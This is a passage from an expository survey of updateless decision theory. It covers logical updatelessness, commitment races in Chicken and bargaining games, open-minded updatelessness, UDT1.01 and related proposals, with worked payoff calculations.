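Wyeth mentions a possible solution within updateless decision theory: a prior that makes nearly every commitment look bad until the agent has become smart. He would welcome such a prior but doesn't know how to construct one. An agent could also avoid the problem by committing itself when it is first created and knows only a few basic facts, but it couldn't think through every possible commitment at once. Wyeth sees this as the practical reason for honouring commitments retroactively, once the agent has had time to notice that they would have been valuable. His own alternative, in which the agent commits based only on what it knows now, is also dangerous if the agent can rewrite itself as soon as it exists.

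### Handing control to a stronger self

Wyeth also reports that Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, compares the relation between an agent's past and current selves to the problem of aligning an AI with its makers. Garrabrant set out the idea in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). "Robust delegation" is his name for a group of problems in which a limited agent tries to get a more powerful one to do what the limited agent wants. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the powerful one, but may have trouble staying in control. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI.

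With ordinary observations, an updateless agent avoids these problems. The standard models assume that it knows all of mathematics from the start, so it never becomes more powerful. It can choose a complete policy at the start, as in UDT 1.1, understanding everything the policy requires, and its later selves can follow that policy without thinking.

An agent that is still learning mathematics can't do this. Its later selves will know theorems that it has never considered, and it can't list a response to each one. Instead, it has to choose a complicated program and let that program run. According to Garrabrant, this is why updatelessness is easy for observations and hard for logic. With observations, the agent hands control to a simple policy that it understands, but with logic it hands control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand.

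Garrabrant argues that past and future selves can avoid conflict only if a single centre of control governs the agent throughout its life. This centre must be simple enough for the agent to follow in its first moments, when it can hardly calculate anything. The agent must also keep acting on the centre's behalf much later, when the agent has become a powerful optimiser and is far more complex than the centre.

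Demski's early market is such a centre, and it has trouble writing instructions for the later self. "Always pay" is easy to understand but ignores what the later self will learn. If the instruction is "do whatever looks best under Pₙ", the later self will use everything it knows, and will refuse when Omega asks for the $10. The earlier self would like the later self to use what it has learned, except for the facts the earlier self would have wanted to gamble on, but it has to give that instruction before it knows what most of those facts are.

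## Bargaining with agents who respond to what you know

Another agent's decision, unlike a digit of pi, might depend on what others plan to do about it. If the other agent is a program, its decision is a mathematical fact that an agent with enough computing power could work out in advance. But the program may have worked out how that agent will react to the result. In Dai's bargain over paperclips and staples, one side had to guess how the other would act. When two agents bargain directly, both have to guess, and each may gain by committing before it knows what the other will do.

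### A game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are only an illustration.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 2 each | Agent 1, opponent 3 |
| Agent goes straight | Agent 3, opponent 1 | −10 each |

Suppose the agent can calculate the opponent's move before choosing its own. Its best response is to go straight if the opponent swerves and to swerve if the opponent goes straight. But an opponent that foresees this policy will go straight, and the agent will get 1. If the agent's policy were to go straight whatever it calculated, the same opponent would swerve and the agent would get 3. So the earlier self wants the later self to ignore the calculation, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. But a later self that has calculated that the opponent will go straight would rather swerve,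 because 1 is better than −10.

Ignoring the calculation is dangerous if the opponent may not yield. Let q be the earlier self's probability that the opponent will swerve if the agent commits to going straight. Committing is worth 3q − 10(1 − q) = 13q − 10. Suppose that if the agent stays responsive instead, an opponent who would have yielded to the commitment still swerves, as does the agent, and both get 2. An opponent who would not have yielded goes straight, and the agent swerves and gets 1. Staying responsive is worth 2q + (1 − q) = q + 1, so the earlier self should commit if q is above 11/12, or about 0.92.

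At q = 0.95, committing is worth 2.35 and staying responsive is worth 1.95, so the agent commits. If the opponent starts with the same belief, it makes the same calculation and commits too. They crash and get −10 each, when they could have had 2 each by staying responsive. Both calculated correctly, but from the mistaken belief that the other would probably stay responsive.

More accurate beliefs would prevent most of the damage. Suppose a share c of all drivers have committed to going straight, and everyone knows what c is. A driver who commits gets 3 − 13c on average and one who stays responsive gets 2 − c, so committing is better only while c is below 1/12. If the share settles at that level, one meeting in 144 ends in a crash and drivers average about 1.92, slightly less than the 2 they would get if nobody could commit.

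Good's theorem about free information also doesn't apply in this example, because it assumes that states are independent of acts, and here the opponent's move depends on the agent's policy. At q = 0.95, an agent that could secretly learn the opponent's move would expect 3 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 = 2.90, which is more than it would expect from committing. But if the opponent foresees that the agent will look and respond, it goes straight and the agent gets 1. Looking is worse than committing if the chance that the opponent foresees it is above about 29 per cent.

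### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that hurry to commit before anyone else does. He calls them consequentialists in the narrow sense that they look only at the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins.

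"First" here means before learning of the other agent's commitments, regardless of clock time. Each agent gives in to the commitments it has learned about so far, so it can lose by thinking about its opponent. Soto points out that this does not require a detailed simulation, since even a little reasoning about the opponent's incentives may reveal what the opponent will do. An agent that has noticed this problem therefore has a reason to commit immediately, while its opinions are still vague.

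Becoming updateless means making many commitments at once, and no real agent can first work out all the mathematics that bears on them. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a meeting between two updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Demski had thought that updateless decision theory was the ideal and that only the details were missing, but he came to suspect that it was wrong in spirit. He connected this with its trouble handling logical uncertainty.

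Commitments can clash even if nobody intends to bully anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than you would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

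The two standards can differ a good deal. Suppose Ann and Ben have $10 to divide, and Ann has no use for more than $6. Nash's solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 62.5 per cent of their maximum, so Ann gets $3.75 and Ben gets $6.25. If Ann insists on the first solution and Ben on the second, their demands add up to $11.25, and each looks like a bully to the other.

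Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would see such a disaster coming. He answers that they do have a reason to think longer, but the pressure to commit early may still make them commit too soon, perhaps when they know less about the relevant questions than people do now. He isn't certain that the problem is big. He says that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he couldn't bind himself.

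### What an updateless agent may learn

In 2024, Soto argued against the view that superintelligent AIs will avoid such problems just by being updateless. He sees a fundamental trade-off in letting an action depend on a piece of information. The agent can respond better to its situation, but anyone who can control that information, or foresee how the agent will use it, gains some control over the action. The responsive driver never crashes, but its opponent can make it swerve. The driver who always goes straight avoids this manipulation but may crash.

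Soto argues that an agent can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because the same problem arises when it makes that decision with all the information in hand. A driver who has calculated "straight" will decide that the calculation is worth using. If the agent ignores the information when deciding, it is being updateless again and has to rely on its earlier beliefs.

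An agent that knew exactly which situations lay ahead could do better. Soto imagines an agent that expects to need the trillionth digit of pi only if a quiz-show host asks for its parity. This agent could commit to calculating and using the digit only then, and otherwise act as though it had never learned it. Real agents usually can't foresee every situation where a fact will be useful, or every way someone might exploit their use of it.

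Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented a related approach called timeless decision theory, objected that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn or fearing information. An updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. In his view, updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by information, and the agent should never need to stay ignorant, except perhaps when another agent accepts a loss to punish it for knowing something.

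Soto agreed and said he had been simplifying for lay readers when he described agents as "scared" of information. The question is whether and how an agent should let its later actions depend on what it learns. An updateless agent can choose a fully responsive policy if that looks best from its prior, but no rule for when to do so works for every set of beliefs. In the Chicken game, an updateless driver with q = 0.9 values committing at 1.7 and staying responsive at 1.9, so it stays responsive. At q = 0.95, it commits under the same decision rule. Yudkowsky's reply therefore removes the need for ignorance, but two updateless agents may still choose policies that clash.

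Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a Go player improves, it becomes easier for them to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of themselves. More capable bargainers can find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same high level of updatelessness and cooperate easily without falling into commitment races.

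### Making bullying unprofitable

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. If the other considers $5 fair, Yudkowsky recommends agreeing with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so making it, however early, is no better than asking for a fair share.

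A reader of Soto's post proposed something similar for Chicken. Two programs would first try to agree on a fair joint policy, such as a random draw to decide who swerves. The draw is worth 2 to each in the illustration above. If the opponent has instead committed to going straight, the agent also goes straight with some probability s, and otherwise swerves. The opponent then expects 3(1 − s) − 10s = 3 − 13s, which is below 2 once s exceeds 1/13. With s at 8 per cent, the opponent gets 1.96 on average, so it would have done better to accept the fair policy. The agent averages only 0.12, although it could have had 1 by always swerving.

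An agent that follows such a policy defers to its earlier self. Once it knows that the opponent is committed, it would do better to swerve for certain, or to accept the remaining $4 in the division game. Kokotajlo replied that agents who can resist in this way aren't consequentialists in his sense. He hoped that advanced AIs would be able to resist but wasn't confident that they would, because under experts' standard accounts of rationality, an agent should choose its best response to what the other has done.

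This kind of resistance depends on both sides having similar ideas of fairness. Soto asked why an opponent should accept the agent's idea of fairness instead of punishing anyone who doesn't share its own. If Ann uses Yudkowsky's rule when Ben demands $6.25, she agrees with a probability just below 5/6.25, or 80 per cent. Ben expects slightly less than $5 and Ann about $3, and roughly one time in five they both get nothing. This is far better than a war, but the disagreement still wastes about $2 on average.

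*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) ended with a similarly limited claim. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) Its author originally thought an agent could easily resist another's influence by not simulating the other until it had committed, but within days reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The author still hoped the proposed solution would stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

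Wei Dai, who had been thinking about such problems since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He thought the solution might instead look like everyone trying to win the races as cleverly as possible, or like a messy mixture of racing and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he couldn't resolve. He had described properties a solution would need but hadn't claimed to have one.

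### Revising a commitment when a new possibility comes to mind

An agent may also make a bad commitment because it never thought of a possibility that would have changed its mind. Its prior gives that possibility no probability, so the agent can't allow for it in its policy. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a way for an updateless agent to revise its commitments when it thinks of a new hypothesis.

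Their main example is also a game of Chicken, with different payoffs. Alice faces a predictor that moves first but can foresee her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor goes straight only if it foresees that she would swerve in response. Alice therefore plans to go straight whatever the predictor does, and expects it to swerve.

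Then the predictor goes straight. It now occurs to Alice that some predictors might be "crazy" and go straight regardless of her policy. A closed-minded agent ignores the new hypothesis, keeps to its plan and crashes. An open-minded agent uses what it now understands to judge what probability it should have given the crazy type at the outset, then follows the policy that would have been best at that probability.

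Let c be this revised starting probability. Always going straight is worth −10c, because Alice crashes only into crazy predictors. A policy of swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1, since even a normal predictor will then go straight. So Alice should swerve if c is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, going straight is worth −5 and she swerves.

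Alice is still updateless, because she adds a hypothesis to her prior without conditioning on having seen the predictor go straight. With c at 5 per cent, her original policy is worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she keeps to it. But a normal predictor would have foreseen that policy and swerved, so the predictor in front of her must be crazy and she will certainly crash. Open-mindedness helps her only when she has overlooked a possibility that she should have taken seriously, so she can still lose a gamble that she would endorse after considering every such possibility.

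It also gives opponents a new way to exploit her. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can make her think of them by going straight. She then gets −1, although a normal predictor would have swerved if she had stayed closed-minded. Macé and colleagues consider an alternative in which the agent revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't make it exploitable. But then Alice has to keep going straight even if c is 1/2. They show that an agent can't always both follow the policy its revised prior favours and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first, and accept that opponents will sometimes exploit the agent.

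An open-minded agent may still want to bind its later self, so it isn't always dynamically consistent. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons: a fixed policy may take less computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs that it doesn't currently endorse, and other agents may treat it differently if it is closed-minded. They suggest, for example, that others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The pressure that drives commitment races can therefore lead an open-minded agent to become closed-minded.

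The proposal also doesn't determine what the revised prior should be. Under one popular principle, adding a new hypothesis should leave the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Critics answer that thinking of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Soto therefore sees open-mindedness as a way to explore which partial commitments look good by an agent's current beliefs, not as an escape from his trade-off.

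Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty for later work. In their example, Alice had never considered that the predictor might be crazy, which is different from having considered it and thought it unlikely. Calculation can blur this distinction. While working out what an opponent will do, an agent may discover a strategy it had never imagined and also prove that the opponent will use it. An open-minded agent should add the strategy to its prior, but if it also acts on the proof, the opponent can again control the agent through what the agent calculates. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, uses the term more broadly for approaches that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence, though such an approach still has to specify which changes to allow.

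## Rules for deferring on some questions only

An agent can defer to its earlier self on some questions and not on others, and several writers have proposed rules for choosing which. The following example tests all of these rules. In the morning, an agent has no idea whether a distant digit of pi is even. At noon, it runs a quick test that is right 95 per cent of the time, whether the digit is even or odd, and the result is "even". By evening, it has finished the full calculation and knows that the digit is even. Omega then asks for the usual $10. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $100 to an agent that would pay when the digit is even.

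| Self | Probability that the digit is even | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.5 | $45 |
| Noon | 0.95 | −$4.50 |
| Evening | about 1 | about −$10 |

The morning self wants the agent to pay, and the other two don't. The agent's two earlier selves therefore disagree, so the rule "Defer to your earlier self" needs to specify which one to follow.

### Following the last self that did not know

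In *UDT1.01*, the LessWrong author Diffractor (2024) distinguishes plannable observations, which an agent could prepare a response to in advance, from unplanned ones, which it couldn't or didn't prepare for. The usual policy is a lookup table from observations to responses. To fill it in, the agent has to calculate, for example, how its conduct in a war would affect the chance of war breaking out. The results of these calculations are also observations, because they change what the agent does, but the table has no entries for them. Adding those entries leaves the same problem, because choosing the responses takes further calculations, whose results have no entries either.

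The table would also be enormous. After 20 yes-or-no observations, an agent could be in any of about a million situations, so fully recording how its behaviour in each one affects each of the others would take about a trillion numbers.

UDT1.01 is a procedure for an agent that can't write such a table. It is meant only to ensure that the agent never expects to do worse than it would have done by fixing an action in advance and ignoring everything unplanned. When it has to act, the agent estimates what would change if it were slightly more inclined to take each action, then takes the action with the best total.

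That total includes effects on the future, such as being $10 poorer, and effects on the past, as when a researcher decides whether to release a virus by predicting whether the victim will pay. It also includes effects on other branches, which are situations that might have arisen instead, such as the digit being odd. The act affects the past and other branches because somebody predicted it, not because anything travels backwards in time or between branches.

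The agent uses its current beliefs to evaluate effects on the future. For other effects, it uses the beliefs of the most recent self that could still have committed to an action and had not yet learned the relevant fact. For an effect on a past event, this is the last self for which the event was still unsettled. For an effect on another branch, it is the last self that didn't know which branch it would end up in.

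In the example, the evening self is too recent to defer to. It knows that the digit is even, so it gives the odd branch no weight, and the selves before it would not have wanted the agent to reason that way. A much earlier self is also a poor choice. If it expects a later self to know more and still be able to commit, it would rather leave the decision to that self, because thinking longer helps. Future selves may know even more, but the agent doesn't have their beliefs yet.

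The rule uses only belief states that the agent really had, so it avoids the problem of impossible suppositions here. If the agent instead consulted the self it would have been if the digit were odd, there may be no fact about what that self would believe, since pi's digits could not have been different. That self was also never in the agent's past, so it never had the power to bind the agent.

The self this rule picks depends on which branches the payment affects. Suppose paying in the evening earns a reward only in the branch where the noon test pointed to "even" and the digit then turned out to be odd. The noon self was the last one that didn't know whether this would happen, and it gave this a probability of 0.05, so the agent refuses. Now suppose paying also earns a reward in the branches where the noon test pointed to "odd". The noon self already knew it wasn't in one of those, so the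 last self that didn't know is the morning one, and by its beliefs the agent should pay.

The constraint is soft, because the agent counts the earlier self's wishes as one amount among others in the total. Suppose the agent discovers in the evening that it needs the $10 for the fare to a job that pays $500. By the morning self's probabilities, paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 = −$200, so the agent keeps the money, even though the morning self never thought about fares. A promise worth keeping when a life is at stake may not be worth keeping when the whole world is. If the agent can easily do both, it should.

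UDT1.01 adds another term for cases where an earlier self expects its later self to misjudge the value of an act, as in the case of the trader with the bank lock.

UDT1.01 addresses some of the worries about permanent mistakes better than a fixed prior does. In the weekly prime-number game, an agent whose fixed prior says that half of all 100-digit numbers are prime keeps paying forever. Under UDT1.01, the agent would instead consult its most recent self that didn't know whether this week's number was prime. Once the agent has learned that only about one in 230 of these numbers is prime, that self knows it too, so the agent stops paying.

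More generally, one can compare the probability of the agent's present situation with how much its behaviour there influences the past. If the agent had a 1 per cent chance of reaching this situation, but its choice here shifts the probability of an important early event by 3 percentage points, the agent will tend to choose based on how its choice affects that event. An agent outgrows its early foolishness if such situations become rare over time.

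They don't always become rare. The agent may suspect that it lives in a world where it is punished at the very start if it would ever depart from a certain plan. No later evidence can refute this, because the agent can always suppose that it exists only inside the prediction that determines the punishment. To keep such suspicions from permanently controlling the agent's choices, a designer has to assume a limit on the total influence that the agent's later choices have on any one earlier event.

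A difficulty remains even then, because learning comes in degrees. In the version of the prime-number game with a $1,000 reward, suppose one agent finds that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, and then finds a larger factor. Its last ignorant self gave "prime" a probability of about 1/61, which makes paying worth $6.45. Another agent tries the larger factor first. Its last ignorant self gave "prime" a probability of about 1/230, which makes paying worth −$5.61. If Omega's prediction changes only whether the number is prime, the first agent pays and the second refuses, although they can now prove the same things about the number.

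The agent's beliefs about who influences whom are a bigger problem. When the structure of the situation is known from the start, all of an agent's selves agree about what paying does in other branches. When the agent has to work out that structure, selves that have calculated different things may disagree and work against each other. UDT1.01 also has the same trouble with the button game as UDT 1.0, because it looks only for small improvements to what the agent already expects to do.

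A proof shows that, whatever an agent currently does in some situation, mixing in a little UDT1.01 improves its prospects at least as much as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. But the proof relies on strong assumptions, and Diffractor could not use a logical inductor to supply the beliefs.

### Evidence that the predictor takes as given

The two answers in the example differ because they assume different things about which branches the payment affects. Demski and colleagues isolate this choice in a problem called counterfactual mugging with evidence. Omega uses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely. Before the official toss, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses. If the official toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads and gives it $100 if it would have paid. This description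 leaves open which demonstration tosses Omega imagines the agent seeing.

In version A, the imagined tosses are the ones that the agent really saw. The agent should estimate the coin's bias from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Eight heads out of eight give 0.9, so the agent should pay. Nine out of nine give exactly 10/11, and after ten out of ten the agent should refuse.

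In version B, Omega considers every possible result of the demonstration tosses and gives the reward with a probability equal to the total chance that the agent would have paid. The agent should pay even after ten heads in a row. A coin with an unknown bias of this kind comes up heads half the time on average, so always paying is worth $45, as it was with a fair coin.

The noon test can take the place of the demonstration tosses. In version A, Omega changes the digit but keeps the result of the test. In version B, it also allows for what the test would have shown if the digit had been even, which is "even" 95 per cent of the time and "odd" 5 per cent of the time. These are the values of the possible policies in the morning:

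| When Omega asks, the agent | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| always pays | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| pays only if the test pointed to "odd" | $47.25 | $2.25 |
| pays only if the test pointed to "even" | −$2.25 | $42.75 |
| always refuses | $0 | $0 |

In version A, the morning self wants the agent to use the test, which is worth an extra $2.25. In version B, using it would lose nearly the whole gain. So when the test indicates "even" and Omega asks for payment, the agent should refuse in version A and pay in version B, and the morning self endorses both answers.

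Demski and colleagues use a standard formula to explain the difference. Let φ be a statement about what the agent does in some situation, and let o range over the things that it might observe, exactly one of which will happen. Then

E(u | φ) = Σₒ P(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o)

This is the split by observation from the die example, except that the agent's actions may now affect every term. The agent will act in a branch as if it had updated if φ makes almost no difference to the expected utility of the other branches or to the probability of any branch. It can then ignore the other terms, because they are almost the same whatever it does.

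Let φ be "I pay if the test pointed to 'even', and otherwise I refuse". In version A, φ loses $4.50 on average in the branch where the test points to "even" and changes nothing in the other branch, so the agent can ignore that other branch. In version B, φ loses $4.75 in the "even" branch but gains $90.25 in the other, where the digit is probably odd and Omega is probably rewarding payers. Each branch has a probability of 1/2, so the overall average is the $42.75 in the table.

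*Doubts about Updatelessness* draws a similar rule from its example of the auxiliary bit. The proof of Good's theorem works for policies as well as actions if the predictor keeps the evidence fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. An agent should therefore update on everything the predictor keeps fixed before choosing a policy for the rest. The post concludes that these problems have more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds. It also notes that the theorem doesn't strictly cover logical inductors, because the proof relies on ordinary probabilities.

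This is the clearest account of when to defer, but it assumes that the agent knows what the predictor holds fixed. Demonstration tosses are separate from the official toss, so Omega can change one and leave the others alone. The parts of a calculation may not be separate in this way. If the noon test and the full calculation are different programs, Omega can replace the output of just one. But if the noon result is an early stage of the full calculation, Omega has to decide where its changes begin, and the agent may be unable to find out where that is.

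The formula also gives a real reasoner no way to obtain the morning self's probabilities. Demski and colleagues don't yet know what conditions would make an agent that uses a logical inductor act as if it had updated wherever that is an advantage. They want this behavior because it would keep the agent's unreliable early beliefs from doing much harm.

One difficulty is that calculation changes an agent's beliefs about many things at once, and no short list of sentences sums up what it has learned. Counting the agent's entire belief state as its observation doesn't solve this by itself, because the agent has no probability for that observation. A sentence that lists every price in tomorrow's market is far longer than any sentence traded in today's market. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed constraints on an inductor's beliefs about such long sentences. Under these constraints,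 the inductor's price changes again count as ordinary updates on observations.

An agent could also judge a policy by its average payoff, without deferring to earlier selves. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski describes an agent that faces a sequence of problems with a fixed list of strategies. It keeps its current strategy until another's average payoff is higher by more than a set margin, then switches. If Omega plays the game with successive digits of pi, always paying earns an average of about $45, so the agent learns to pay even though it can calculate every digit.

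The average depends on which problems the sequence contains. Paying is worth $45 over all digits, −$4.50 over the digits for which a quick test points to "even", and −$10 over the digits that are even. The morning, noon and evening selves gave these same values, so choosing a sequence raises the same question as choosing a self. Demski recommends the broader sequence when there is no reason to prefer a narrower one. His agent also fails when a single early decision affects every later problem, because it ignores that effect.

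A commenter compared the method to "un-updating", in which an agent starts from what it knows now and pretends not to know a particular fact. Demski thought the two were different, because un-updating would mean winding the inductor back, whereas his agent uses its latest beliefs and in effect pretends not to know which problem in the sequence it faces.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

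A commenter on Soto's 2024 post suggested a simpler rule that depends only on where the information came from, not on the predictor's methods. Under this rule, an agent updates on whatever it calculates and stays updateless about whatever it observes. Such an agent would pay Omega in the coin version of counterfactual mugging and refuse in the version with a fixed digit of pi. It would also pay if the position of the digit were drawn at random, because the draw is an observation and about half of the positions hold an even digit.

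The commenter drew the line there for two reasons. Such an agent has no incentive to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races end reasonably. It can also still cooperate in the problems with predictors that are likely to come up in practice. It does badly in a world full of muggings that depend on mathematics, but the commenter couldn't see why there would be many of them. An agent that expected one could prepare in other ways, such as building another agent to play.

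Soto doubted that a sharp boundary separates what an agent calculates from what it observes. In the 1950s, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine attacked the distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. On his view, beliefs form a web, and experience can give us reason to revise any of them, including beliefs about logic and mathematics. If he was right, there is no such boundary. Soto admitted that this might not cause problems in practice.

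The commenter replied that a designer can set the boundary by specifying a prior over possible universes and a channel through which observations arrive. The agent is then updateless about whatever comes through the channel and updates on whatever it computes internally. Different agents could set the boundary in different places, as long as they could talk about the unclear cases.

This produces a definite rule, but the rule can treat the same fact in two ways. An agent pays if it reads the parity of the digit from a calculator's display, because that counts as an observation, but refuses if it does the same calculation in its head. If Omega rewards only those who would still pay after finding "even", the earlier self would spend up to $45 to stop its later self from doing the calculation. The rule therefore sometimes gives an agent a reason not to think. The commenter accepted losses in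 this kind of game, and the size of those losses depends on how often the games occur.

Soto was more worried about other agents. He would give up the advantages of committing before calculating if he were sure that everyone else would too. But as in Chicken, any one agent can gain by committing first, even though agents do well if they all keep to such an arrangement.

Soto thought it fairly unlikely that all superintelligences would settle on this arrangement, because they may start with very different priors and make commitments before evidence brings their beliefs together. He added that telling everyone to use the correct decision theory wouldn't solve the problem, since they may disagree about which theory that is. The commenter asked why it should matter if a few agents behave this way, and saw Soto's own bargaining cases more as examples of the danger of ignoring calculations than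 as a reason to ignore them. In Chicken, at least, a driver who updates on calculations risks getting 1 instead of 2, while two who ignore them risk −10 each.

They also disagreed about how far an agent could protect itself by making special commitments. Soto pointed out that the agent would have to choose these commitments before it had thought much, so they might be bad ones. The commenter didn't claim to have solved this, and was willing to lose some value to avoid the "mess" that comes with ignoring one's own calculations.

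### Committing on what the agent knows now

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* goes further than the commenter in its willingness to commit, and drops deference altogether. Wyeth proposes that an agent use everything it knows at the time, including mathematics, to evaluate possible commitments, and bind itself to those that look good, without considering what an earlier self would have wanted. Decision theorists use "Son of X" for the agent that a follower of theory X would rewrite itself into, so this proposal is Son of EDT (evidential decision theory).

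In the example, the result depends on when the agent first thinks about Omega. In the morning, it binds itself to pay, because paying is worth $45. At noon, it expects to lose $4.50 by paying and makes no commitment, and in the evening it expects to lose $10. An agent that hears of the game only when Omega asks for the money will refuse. Wyeth thinks we can reasonably ask an agent to succeed only in the problems it foresaw.

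His proposal avoids the permanent errors he objects to in updateless agents. An agent that was wrong about prime numbers last year doesn't have to honour what it would have promised then. He also rejects the usual motive for going back to a state of complete ignorance, which is to do well across all mathematically possible worlds. He sees no direct reason to believe that such worlds exist, and he expects agents that care only about the actual universe to outcompete locally any agents that care about the others.

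The approach is still weakest for an agent that can rewrite itself as soon as it exists, because the commitments it makes then will bind it later just as an updateless agent's prior would. Wyeth thinks there is some protection against this, since an agent may have to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should rewrite itself, and by then it will know more than it did at the start. He also thinks it is plainly unsafe to give a newly created agent the tools to modify itself unless someone can undo the changes and restart it, and he doesn't blame the decision theory for this.

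The proposal is therefore more like early policy selection than it first seems. In both, a weaker version of the agent chooses the program that a stronger version will run. Policy selection uses a formula to set the time of this choice, whereas in Son of EDT the agent can make it at any time.

Another complaint about "Son of" agents is that even someone who understands evidential decision theory (EDT) may have little idea what its followers would turn themselves into. One answer is that anyone who trusts an agent's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and anyone who doesn't already had a problem before the agent replaced itself. Wyeth concedes that Son of EDT isn't a clean theory and that the agent may modify itself repeatedly in increasingly strange ways, but he suspects that people could still analyse the outcome for the problems they care about. He also observes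 that people who debate decision theory are using everything they know to choose a policy for future agents, so it isn't obvious that they could do better than his procedure.

### Choosing what to ignore

All of these rules pick out some information for the agent to ignore. Soto has tried to describe the whole range of such choices. In his account, a decision procedure updates on a piece of information if some of its actions would be different if that information were different. An updateless commitment is a commitment not to update on a certain set of information. Agents range from completely updateful, ignoring nothing, to completely updateless, ignoring everything they could learn.

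In the example, the agent could learn the results of the noon test and the full calculation. If it ignores both, it acts on the morning self's probability and pays. If it ignores only the full calculation, it acts on the noon self's probability and refuses, which is the best policy in version A. If it ignores neither, it also refuses when Omega asks, but it would have refused even if the noon test had pointed to "odd".

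With two pieces of information, there are four sets to choose from, and with 30 there are more than a billion. Some of these commitments are more updateless than others, because they ignore everything the others ignore and something else. But many can't be ranked. If two agents each ignore only one fact, and the facts are different, neither is more updateless because each uses a fact the other ignores.

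The fourth set in the example contains only the noon test. Ignoring that test changes nothing, because an agent that uses the full calculation doesn't need a quick test of the same digit. Soto notes that pieces of information often overlap like this, and that learning some can reveal others. He isn't sure that anyone could divide what a realistic agent might learn into independent pieces, and he suspects that the pieces would look very strange.

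A real agent also can't list everything it might learn. It has never thought of most mathematical statements, and it might see whether some of them are true as soon as it reads them. So in practice it has to commit to a program that decides, case by case, what it will take into account. Because there are infinitely many statements, there are more sets of statements than programs, so some commitments that are possible in theory can't be adopted by any agent.

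Such a program might be a crude filter that rejects any message containing a certain word, which is easy to predict but will often discard the wrong things. It might instead run a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each new piece of information to decide whether to pass it on. The copy would have better judgement, but it has to take in the information to judge it, so someone who wanted to manipulate the agent could try to manipulate the copy.

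The agent has to choose a program without knowing everything the program will do. It can study the program further before committing, but it may learn something it would have been better off not using. At each step it can think more about a statement or a program, or stop and commit. A reader suggested intermediate options, such as ignoring a fact with a certain probability, or making a provisional commitment that the agent can undo only after a large amount of computation. Soto agreed that randomising would fit into his account.

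The account describes the options without ranking them. Soto doubts that refining it would help much in deciding which kind of updatelessness to build into an agent. He thinks people would have to study the particular facts an agent might learn and programs it might adopt, and he isn't certain that even this would do more good than harm.

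## When an agent has no need to bind its later self

An agent has to decide what to ignore only when its earlier self wants to restrict its later self. Researchers have proved that, for a few idealised designs, the earlier self doesn't want to do this if the agent's situation and beliefs meet certain conditions. These proofs cover what the agent learns by observation, but nobody has fully extended them to what it learns by calculation.

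### An update that keeps the other branches

Ordinary updating discards all information about the situations that an agent has ruled out. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy devised an update that keeps a summary of them. This update is part of infra-Bayesianism, her theory of agents that can't settle on a single probability distribution. Such an agent considers a set of possible environments, each with its own probabilities, and ranks each policy by its expected utility in the environment where that policy does worst.

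With ordinary updating, this kind of agent is dynamically inconsistent even in simple bets. For example, suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black and yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins $9. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and wins $9 if the bet is correct.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on black is worth $6 whatever the mixture, because it wins on all 60 black and yellow balls. A plan to bet on red may be worth only $3, because there may be no yellow balls. But once the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow, black looks worse, because a bet on black is worthless if the urn contains no black balls, while a bet on red is worth at least $3. The earlier self would therefore pay up to $3 to bind its later self to black.

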